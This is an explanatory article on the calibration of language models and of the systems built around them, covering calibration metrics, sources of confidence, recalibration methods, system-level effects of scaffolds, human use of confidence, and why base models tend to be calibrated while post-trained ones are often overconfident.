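# Calibration of deployed AI systems and calibration of the underlying model

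## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

Calibration means that confidence matches how often predictions are correct. If a weather forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days, the forecaster is calibrated at the 80% level if it rains on about eighty of them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. If a model gives a confidence with each answer, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be correct. People and other programs use these confidences to decide which answers to accept and which to check, so misleading ones do harm even when the model is usually right.

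Suppose a model passes this test on questions about household appliances, so the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A manufacturer then builds the model into a help service. The service searches the company's manuals, adds the passages it finds to the model's input, and shows customers the model's answer and its confidence. Some of the manuals are out of date, and the model repeats their contents. Only 65% of the answers that customers see with 80% confidence are right, so the service is miscalibrated even though the model hasn't changed.

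The *model* is the trained network alone, which takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A *base model* has been trained only to predict text. A *post-trained model* is a base model trained further to follow instructions, please human raters or solve tasks. The *scaffold* is everything developers build around the model: prompts, settings that control how it picks tokens, rules for choosing among several answers, document search, tools, and the loop that runs them all. The model and scaffold together make up the *system*, which is what users interact with. Calibration is easiest to define for a model that answers one question at a time. For a system, one must first decide what counts as an answer and when to measure the confidence.

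### From the definition to a number

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a paper behind much of the current interest in the subject, define perfect calibration as

Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A model is calibrated if, among its answers with confidence p, the share that are correct is p. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so no single answer can confirm or refute it. It also depends on which questions are in the collection, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) includes this dependence in its formal definition. A model may be calibrated on trivia and badly overconfident on mathematics, so a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the questions.

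With a finite set of answers, few share exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence, one point per bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal; points below it show overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one figure, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin counting in proportion to the number of answers in it:

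ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

For example, a model might give 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75 are correct, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 55 are correct. The two points fall 15 and 5 percentage points below the diagonal, so the ECE is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.10.

The *Brier score*, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, each correct answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. The hundred answers at 90% confidence average 0.21, and the hundred at 60% average 0.25. The Brier score for all 200 is 0.23.

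If we replace all of the model's confidences with 65%, the ECE drops to zero, because 130 of the 200 answers are correct. The Brier score becomes 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, which is slightly better than before. But these perfectly calibrated confidences don't help a reader who has time to check only half of the answers, because they don't indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong.

A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains the result. Consider a group of answers with confidence p and accuracy q. Their mean squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and a little algebra, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out line by line, turns this into (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The (p − q)² part is miscalibration. The q(1 − q) part is the error that would remain if the confidence were exactly right. Averaged over all groups, the remaining error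 equals the score of a constant forecast at the overall accuracy, minus the variance of the groups' accuracies around that overall figure. Hence

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Despite its name, *reliability* is the calibration error, so lower is better. *Resolution* measures how far apart the groups are in accuracy, and *uncertainty* depends only on the share of correct answers. For the 200 answers, the three terms give 0.0125 − 0.0100 + 0.2275 = 0.23. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls a forecast useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. The 200 confidences narrowly miss this standard, which is why a constant confidence scores better.

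They do contain information, though, and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) isolates it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. There are 130 × 70 = 9,100 such pairs here. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 3,375 of them and ties in 4,350, so the AUROC is 0.61, against 0.5 for the constant. This is the usual measure of *discrimination*, how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. If someone lowered the 90% to 75% and the 60% to 55%, to match what actually happened, the confidences would be calibrated and keep their ranking:

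| Confidences for the 200 answers | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as given | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 0.0100 | 0.2300 | 0.61 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 75% and 55%, corrected | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.2175 | 0.61 |

ECE also depends on the choice of bins, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. Suppose that 75 of the 60% answers had been correct instead of 55. The model would then be 15 points too cautious at 60% and 15 points too confident at the other level, for an ECE of 0.15. If all 200 answers go into one wide bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is zero. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted a summer of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different diagrams with 9,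 10 and 11 bins. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found that the ECE of one language model confidence signal rose from 0.034 to 0.050 when they used 15 bins instead of 10.

### Where the confidence comes from

All of this assumes that each answer comes with a confidence. A weather forecaster states one, but a researcher studying a language model has to choose how to obtain it, and there are three common ways.

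*Token probability* comes straight from the network's output. On a multiple-choice question, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) takes the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, rescales them to sum to one, and uses the largest as the confidence. The choice of normalisation affects measured calibration; *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that it shifted ECE by 0.149 on average. When the model writes its answer freely, researchers usually average the probabilities of the answer's tokens. That average partly measures wording, because a model may be certain that the capital of France is Paris and still divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence.

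*Stated confidence* is a number, such as "85%", that the model writes when prompted for its confidence. It works with any model, including the many commercial models whose providers do not expose token probabilities.

*Sampled agreement* is the share of responses that give the same answer when the model is asked a question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If seven of ten responses give the same answer, the confidence in that answer is 70%. For free-form answers, Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to reduce each response to a short standard form, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Sampling ten responses takes ten runs of the model instead of one.

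A model's token probabilities can be much better calibrated than its stated confidence. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options each, Karmakar and Chatterjee measured an ECE of 0.085 for the token probabilities of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, and 0.625 for its stated confidence. The model answered 23% of the questions correctly but stated much higher confidence. All five of their main models were overconfident on MMLU-Pro, though on easier tasks the gap was small or went in either direction. Across 23 open models on multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues also found that token probability was the best calibrated, followed by sampled agreement and then stated numbers. In a smaller check with free-form answers, token probability lost its advantage. Its ECE was 0.537, compared with 0.490 for probabilities translated from the model's verbal hedges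 ("probably", "I think"), and both figures are poor.

The ranking of signals also depends on the measure. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals from small Qwen models on 842 questions, after correcting each signal's calibration. Stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068 for sampled agreement. But sampled agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%, much like the constant 65% above.

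The signals may disagree because they measure different things. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran of Google DeepMind had models answer a question and state their confidence. Each model was later shown its answer and had to either pass it on to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Token probability did not show this gap in the four models where Kumaran compared the two signals, and it predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. On this evidence, a stated confidence of 90% is better read as a sign that the model will keep its answer than as an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

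The token probability of an answer depends on the prompt, so it should not be treated as the model's "real" confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Average token confidence was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. The AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so it ranked answers better than token probability did after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. A calibration figure should therefore be reported with its source of confidence and its prompt.

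Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users, and most programs that consume a model's output, receive only the text. Well-calibrated token probabilities don't help users unless a developer displays them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them, so users can't look up how well calibrated these models are.

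### Correcting a miscalibrated confidence

The last row of the table above, where 90% became 75% and 60% became 55%, shows *recalibration*. This method fits a map from raw confidence to observed accuracy on examples with known answers, then applies the map to new examples. It doesn't change the model itself.

*Temperature scaling* adjusts a network's probabilities with a single parameter, T. The network computes a raw score for each option, and temperature scaling divides every score by T before the scores are converted into probabilities. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities together and a T below 1 pushes them apart. With two options, T = 2 turns 90% into 75% and 60% into 55%, almost exactly the correction needed for the 200 answers. (Sampling temperature uses the same arithmetic to decide which tokens the model writes.) Dividing every score by the same positive number preserves their order,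 so the top option stays on top and accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues choose T by maximising the probability of the correct labels on held-out data. For one image classifier with 110 layers, this cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

*Platt scaling* fits a logistic regression with two parameters, *a* and *b*. It multiplies the raw score by *a*, adds *b*, and converts the result into a probability. Changing *b* shifts all confidences up or down, which temperature scaling can't do. For example, with two options, temperature scaling always leaves 50% at 50%.

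*Isotonic regression* can fit any curve in which accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The usual algorithm sorts the examples by confidence and, wherever a group has lower accuracy than the group just below it, merges the two and assigns them their combined accuracy. This produces a staircase, which Dimitriadis and colleagues also use to draw reliability diagrams because the algorithm determines the bins. The method's flexibility is a disadvantage when there are few labelled examples, and on the 110-layer classifier isotonic regression reduced the ECE only to 5.0%.

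None of these maps can add discrimination that the raw confidence lacks. A strictly increasing map preserves the order of the answers, and therefore the AUROC. Isotonic regression can create ties between neighbouring answers but never reverses their order. Temperature scaling is a partial exception when there are more than two options. It adjusts all the scores at once, so two questions with the same top probability can end up with different ones if only one has a strong runner-up. The limit is most severe for stated confidence. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. A map can lower those numbers to the right average, but it cannot distinguish between two answers that were both stated at 95%.

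Recalibration also assumes, as Guo and colleagues state explicitly, that the labelled examples resemble the cases to come. In the appliance company's case, a map fitted to the model on its own would have left its 80% unchanged, because the answers it gave with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time. Customers would still see 80% next to answers that are right 65% of the time. To fix that, the company would have to collect its labelled examples from the help service itself, with its outdated manuals in place.

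## What does calibration mean for a whole AI system?

The appliance company's model was calibrated and its help service was not. This is no contradiction, because "is it calibrated?" has an answer only after someone has chosen three things. These are the *signal* (the number that serves as the confidence), the *event* (what the number is meant to be the probability of) and the *population* (the cases on which to compare them). The earlier definition of calibration then becomes

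Pr(event | signal = p) = p, for cases drawn from the population.

In the help service, the signal was still the model's stated confidence and the event was still a correct answer, but the population had changed from questions alone to questions with passages from old manuals.

Measured calibration can change with the choice of confidence signal, even when the answers stay the same. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in answers to exam questions when the prompt presented the answers as the model's own rather than the user's, and this made their calibration worse. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a linear predictor on a model's internal activations and obtained well-calibrated estimates of the model's accuracy, which its stated confidence did not reflect.

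It is often unclear which event an AI system's confidence refers to. If a customer service agent proposes a refund with 90% confidence, the 90% could be the probability that the customer is entitled to the refund, that the payment will go through, or that the customer will be satisfied. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), which concerns AI agents for science, therefore asks that confidence have "a clear referent", such as the correctness of a selected action.

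A scaffold can change the mix of questions a model receives, which can affect its calibration even if no one intended that. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%, with more overconfidence on harder questions. Suppose a model's answers at 80% confidence are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 60% of the time on hard ones. If two thirds of these answers are to easy questions, the model is calibrated at 80%. If a developer then sends the easy questions to a cheaper model, the original model receives only hard questions, and its answers at 80% confidence are right 60% of the time.

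Most parts of a scaffold change more than one of the three:

| Added part | Signal | Event | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Agreement among samples may replace token probability | A randomly drawn answer is correct, or at least one of several is | Includes answers that the model gives only occasionally |
| Selection | A verifier's score may replace the model's confidence | The selected answer is correct | Only answers that beat their competitors |
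| Retrieval | The model computes its confidence after reading documents | The answer is correct, or agrees with the documents | Questions paired with whatever the search returned |
| Agent loop | One number per step, or one for the whole task | The task succeeds | Situations that the agent's earlier actions created |

A good score for the model therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to the system. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows with a counterexample that even good scores on every step of an agent's work don't guarantee a good score on the whole task.

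### One answer or many

A model asked the same question twice may answer correctly once and incorrectly once. A confidence score could refer to the chance that one particular answer is correct, or to how often the model would answer the question correctly over many attempts. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call calibration in the first sense *response calibration* and in the second *capability calibration*.

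Let C be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The *expected accuracy* of a model on a question x is

μ(x) = Pr(C = 1), for an answer drawn at random from the model's responses to x.

Expected accuracy differs from sampled agreement. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten has 100% agreement, but its expected accuracy may be close to zero.

For response calibration, the Brier score averages (s − C)² over the questions, where s is the confidence. For capability calibration it averages (s − μ)². If s stays the same whichever answer the model happens to draw, the expected response loss on one question is

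E[(s − C)²] = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

This is the same algebra as in Murphy's decomposition, with repeated answers to one question in place of a group of answers. The last term is the variance of correctness. Averaging over all questions gives the theorem that Yang and colleagues prove:

capability Brier score = expected response Brier score − average variance of correctness.

For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and its confidence is 0.7. The capability loss is zero, but the expected response loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, because each answer is either right or wrong.

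The variance term doesn't contain s, so if two methods assign their confidence before the model answers, both losses rank them in the same order on average. When the confidence can depend on the answer, the best confidence differs between the two targets. The best response confidence is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, which gives little information about μ. Yang and colleagues compared single answers from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with its estimated expected accuracy on trivia questions. Expected accuracy ranged from 0 to 1 both among the questions the model had answered correctly and among those it had answered incorrectly.

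They then tested how well each kind of confidence predicts *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For independent samples,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − μ)^k.

With μ = 0.3, a single attempt usually fails, but 16 attempts include at least one success 99.7% of the time. Someone who sees one wrong answer and substitutes 0 for μ in the formula will predict failure for every k.

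The experiment used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. One predictor used the true correctness of a single response, which is the perfect response-level confidence. Another used the expected accuracy itself. The third was a *probe*, a small linear model that estimates expected accuracy from the network's internal activations before it writes an answer. For the open model Qwen3-8B, the mean squared errors were:

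| Confidence used to predict pass@k | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect response-level confidence | 0.054 | 0.088 | 0.125 | 0.154 |
| Expected accuracy | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Probe | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.013 |

The error of the perfect response-level confidence also grew with k for the two other models, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The near-zero errors in the middle row are unsurprising because expected accuracy is the quantity that pass@k depends on. The probe is a more informative comparison because it had no access to the correct answers at test time, yet its error was lower than that of the perfect response-level confidence at every k for Qwen3-8B.

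The right target depends on who is using the number. A customer reading one answer needs to know whether that answer is right. A developer deciding how many samples to pay for, or which model should receive a question, needs expected accuracy, preferably before any model has answered. Yang and colleagues solved more problems when they used the probe's estimates to divide a fixed budget of samples among questions than when they divided it equally. For gpt-oss-20b, asking the model how likely it was to solve each question worked about as well as the probe.

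Expected accuracy is easy to define for a whole system as the share of repeated runs on the same question that succeed. It depends on the system's settings as well as the network, so changing the sampling temperature can change it.

### Calibrated parts and miscalibrated systems

A system can be underconfident even when the models in it are calibrated. Suppose that two models answer yes-or-no questions for which both answers are equally likely. Each model states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, so both are calibrated, and they make their mistakes independently. The system averages their probabilities. When the models disagree, the average is 50%, which is correct. When they agree, the average is 80%, but both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so an answer they agree on is right 64/68, or about 94%, of the time.

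*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) explains why a group of calibrated models can be underconfident. The group's confidence is the average probability that its members assign to the group's chosen answer. This cannot exceed the average of the members' confidences in their own top answers. If the members' confidences match their accuracy, and the group is more accurate than its average member, the group's confidence must be too low. In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, groups of calibrated image classifiers were underconfident.

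Now suppose that the two models are still right 80% of the time but state 94%, so each is badly overconfident. Their average is 94% when they agree and 50% when they disagree. Both figures are now correct, so the system is calibrated even though neither model is. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that averaging can improve calibration in this way when the individual forecasters are overconfident, but warns that the average may stay overconfident if they are too similar. This is a concern when a system's "two models" are one network with two different prompts. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree, and the system states 94% for answers that are right 80% of the time.

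A system with only one model can also be calibrated when the model alone is not. If a model always states 90% confidence and is right 75% of the time, giving it a good set of manuals might raise its accuracy to 90%. The system would then be calibrated without any change in the model's confidence.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) proves that one method of combining a calibrated person's predictions with a calibrated model's preserves calibration. For teams that assign each case to either the person or the model, it finds that the assignment rule must be calibrated well enough to identify where each predicts better.

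### What should developers calibrate?

Since calibrated parts are neither sufficient nor necessary for a calibrated system, developers could calibrate only the system's output. Wu and Gales recommend this for groups of classifiers. Temperature scaling of the combined output cut the ECE of a group of LeNets, an early and simple type of image network, from 0.116 to 0.022. It made almost no difference for a group of larger networks that was already well calibrated. Calibrating only the output requires just one recalibration map and corrects the number that users see.

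A scaffold often uses confidence estimates before it produces a final answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe chains of planners, retrievers and executors in which confidence determines whether the system acts, asks the user or stops. Correcting the final confidence estimate can't undo an action the system took because an earlier estimate was too high.

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent*, focus on the controller, the part of the scaffold that decides which model or tool to call next. They want it to maintain a probability for something that matters to the task, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests, and update it by Bayes' rule. The controller would treat each model's message as evidence and learn from past tasks how often the code passed after such a message, so the proposal doesn't require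 the language models themselves to be calibrated.

Suppose that half of all programs pass, and that 80% pass when a reviewing model approves them. One approval raises the odds of passing from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. A second, independent approval raises them to 16:1, or 94%, whereas averaging the two 80% estimates would wrongly give 80%. If the second reviewer only repeats the first, however, the probability should stay at 80%. Papamarkou and colleagues therefore raise each piece of evidence to a power that reflects its reliability and independence. With a power of ½, each approval only doubles the odds, so two approvals give 4:1, or 80%.

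The controller can use these probabilities to call another tool only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. However, developers need records of outcomes for each source of evidence, and a poor estimate of how much the sources overlap makes the controller overconfident. *Position* offers an argument and worked designs but no experiment, and it concedes that simple prompting often works well for short tasks with low stakes. It also asks developers to test the calibration of the controller's task-level probabilities, which supplements but doesn't replace a test of the final output.

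Another possible target is the quality of the decisions that people or systems make with a confidence. Calibration helps here because it lets a decision-maker estimate the average cost of each option correctly. But it doesn't guarantee the best decision when the decision-maker has information of their own. Consider 600 patients, each assessed by a doctor and by an AI system that gives the probability of an illness:

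| | AI confidence 40% | AI confidence 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks illness likely | 80 of 100 ill | 140 of 200 ill |
| Doctor thinks illness unlikely | 40 of 200 ill | 40 of 100 ill |
| All patients | 120 of 300 ill | 180 of 300 ill |

The bottom row shows that the AI system is perfectly calibrated. Suppose treatment is worthwhile when the chance of illness is above 75%. The best rule is then to treat only the patients whom the doctor thinks likely to be ill and to whom the AI system gives the *lower* probability. A sensible doctor would take higher AI confidence as a stronger reason to treat, and so would never use this rule. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that there are infinitely many such cases. It proposes calibrating the AI system separately at each level of the doctor's own confidence, so that it would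 show 80%, 70%, 40% and 20% for the four groups. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this correction with 703 people playing an online card game and found that it improved their decisions.

For agents, the probability of failure may also be the wrong number to act on. A 90% chance of failure is no reason to intervene if intervening wouldn't improve the outcome. Lin and colleagues therefore propose estimating how much an intervention would help. Well-calibrated confidence also can't improve a system's decisions if the system ignores it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) notes that research on confidence rarely tests whether models use it to choose their actions when the stakes change.

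Any system that shows people a confidence should at least have a calibrated output, because otherwise the number is wrong for its users no matter how good the components are. If the system acts on intermediate confidences, those need to be checked too. Decision quality is the most relevant target but the hardest to use, because it depends on the consequences of errors and on what the decision-maker already knows.

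### The reader as part of the system

Many systems show no confidence score, so users judge from the text how far to trust an answer. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) define a model as calibrated for a particular reader if that reader makes calibrated forecasts after reading its text. Calibration is then measured on the reader's beliefs, so the same text may be calibrated for an expert and misleading for a beginner. They trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, by rewarding it when a simulated reader of its text gave a high probability to the correct answer to a related question. The resulting model was considerably better calibrated than models trained only for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

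Without such training, readers may learn little about a model's confidence from its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini, all older models, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models' own confidences, which participants didn't see, had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. The participants' estimates were also less well calibrated, and on multiple-choice questions participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

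In a further experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments for which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. Within this subset, people's calibration and discrimination improved. Their own answers did not become more accurate, probably because most of them didn't know enough to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

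People can do better when they have some chance of solving the problem themselves. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI system labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was correct half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points when it was "miscalibrated". With miscalibrated confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it even when the advice was correct.

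However, Fregosi and colleagues call a confidence calibrated if it is high for correct advice or low for wrong advice, and miscalibrated if the reverse is true. In the terms used here, their experiment mostly varies discrimination, because the labels separate right from wrong advice perfectly in one condition and are reversed in the other. The experiment shows that people follow confidence labels, to their benefit or harm, but not how much they would gain if a system corrected its 90% to 75% and kept the same ranking. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) raises the same difficulty. In its preliminary study, 181 people answered exam questions with a language model's help, and they relied on whether a confidence was relatively high or low. The study couldn't separate this from the effect of calibration.

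The best-calibrated probabilities may not be the best ones for teaching people to make calibrated estimates. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of blood cells showed cancerous cells, practised with an image classifier that was 94% accurate, and were then tested without it. One group practised with the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. This group's calibration error (the reliability term of the Brier score) fell from 0.063 to 0.041, because they gave fewer extreme probabilities. Another group practised with corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and therefore close to 0% or 100% most of the time, and their calibration did not improve.

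## How well calibrated is the model on its own?

Measuring how a scaffold affects calibration requires knowing how well calibrated the model is without it. The usual view, that base models are well calibrated and post-trained models are not, goes back to two early studies. One of them, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022), tested base models from the AI company Anthropic on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The probabilities that the largest model gave to the letters closely matched how often those options were correct. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, and became much worse when "none of the above" replaced an option. Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model post-trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses people prefer. This model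 seemed badly miscalibrated, but temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely corrected the problem on three different sets of questions.

OpenAI reported the same contrast in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the base version of GPT-4 was "highly calibrated", and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

### Grouping answers by meaning

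Both studies used multiple-choice questions. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple asked whether base models remain calibrated when they answer in their own words, and if so, why, since nobody trains them to be calibrated.

They group responses with a *collapsing function*, B, which assigns each one to a class according to its meaning, such as "Paris" or "Lyon" for the capital of France. If p(z) is the model's probability of writing the response z, its probability for class k is

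π(k) = Σ p(z), over all responses z with B(z) = k.

There are far too many possible responses to add up, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimate π by sampling 50 responses at temperature 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. They take the most common class as the model's answer and the fraction of responses in that class as its confidence.

The event here is that the *most common* answer is correct. Someone who asks the question once may get a different answer, so a good result on this measure applies to a model whose answers have been sampled many times and counted, which most users don't do.

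### Why would a base model be calibrated?

Pretraining minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the average of −log(the probability the model gave to the text that followed). Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration as a by-product of minimising this loss. Their explanation has three steps, and they fully prove only the first.

**Miscalibration leaves room to lower the loss.** Consider the questions on which a model has confidence c in its top answer, and suppose that it is right on a share a of them. We can adjust the model by multiplying the probability of every response in the top class by a factor f, then rescaling so that the probabilities again sum to one. The average loss changes by

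log(1 − c + cf) − a log f.

At f = 1, which changes nothing, the slope of this expression with respect to log f is c − a. A slightly smaller f therefore lowers the loss if confidence exceeds accuracy, and a slightly larger f lowers it if accuracy exceeds confidence. With 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the best factor is about 0.64, which brings the confidence down to 60% and lowers the loss by about 0.02 per question. If confidence and accuracy match, no factor helps. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any collapsing function, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss. A more general version of the theorem covers models that are only nearly calibrated.

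**Pretraining leaves few easy improvements.** If a simple adjustment would lower the loss, training should already have made it. This assumption is plausible because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible. An earlier theorem partly supports it. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then those adjustments would do little to improve the network with the lowest loss among somewhat larger ones. Real training may not produce that network. The assumption also has to hold separately for each kind of question, because a model that can't be easily improved on average could still be overconfident on trivia and underconfident on arithmetic.

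**The adjustment is easy if the model can predict its answer.** A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it must change the probabilities of the first token, before the answer is settled. Let g be the probability that the response will end up in the top class if it continues with a particular token. The adjustment multiplies that token's probability by 1 − g + gf, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. With the earlier factor of f = 0.64, the token "Paris" (g = 1) is multiplied by 0.64 and "Lyon" (g = 0) by 1. The token "The", which could begin a sentence with either answer (g = 0.7), is multiplied by 0.75. A model that can compute g therefore needs only a little extra arithmetic. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can do it, so a network could represent the adjustment, but the proof doesn't show that training would learn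 it.

Together, the steps predict that a base model will be calibrated on questions for which it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. It only has to register, in effect, that it would answer "Paris" seven times out of ten, whether or not "Paris" is correct. This prediction applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, could be an exception, but Kadavath and colleagues found that their larger base models were well calibrated on it when the prompt listed the options.

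*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar argument for a weaker kind of calibration, which involves a single probability threshold. It also shows that calibration doesn't guarantee reliability, because a calibrated base model has to make mistakes about arbitrary facts it has barely seen. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the model's training text appear exactly once, we should expect it to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

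### Tests on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four sets of open-ended questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen because they were hard for older GPT models). Every prompt contained five solved examples, and the models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the mathematics questions, with step-by-step reasoning.

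Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence. This included models with under a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated, but that was on multiple-choice questions. Base models lost their calibration in mathematics when they reasoned step by step, as the theory predicts, because a model often can't tell what its answer will be before working it out.

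Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The theory doesn't rule out calibration in these models, but it gives no reason to expect it from training that maximises a reward instead of minimising cross-entropy. Rewarding correct answers can produce overconfidence. Suppose a calibrated base model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and over many such questions these answers are right 60% and 40% of the time. A randomly drawn answer is then correct 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, but the model would be correct 60% of the time if it always gave its more common answer. The reward therefore pushes the model towards giving that answer 100% of the time, while the answer is still right only 60% of the time.

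Base and post-trained models usually differ in several ways, because developers apply several kinds of training in a row. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared the base version of Mistral 7B with two post-trained versions. The first had gone through *supervised fine-tuning*, which continues cross-entropy training on example instructions and responses. The second had also gone through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because DPO is the only stage that doesn't use cross-entropy training, but the evidence comes from a single family of models.

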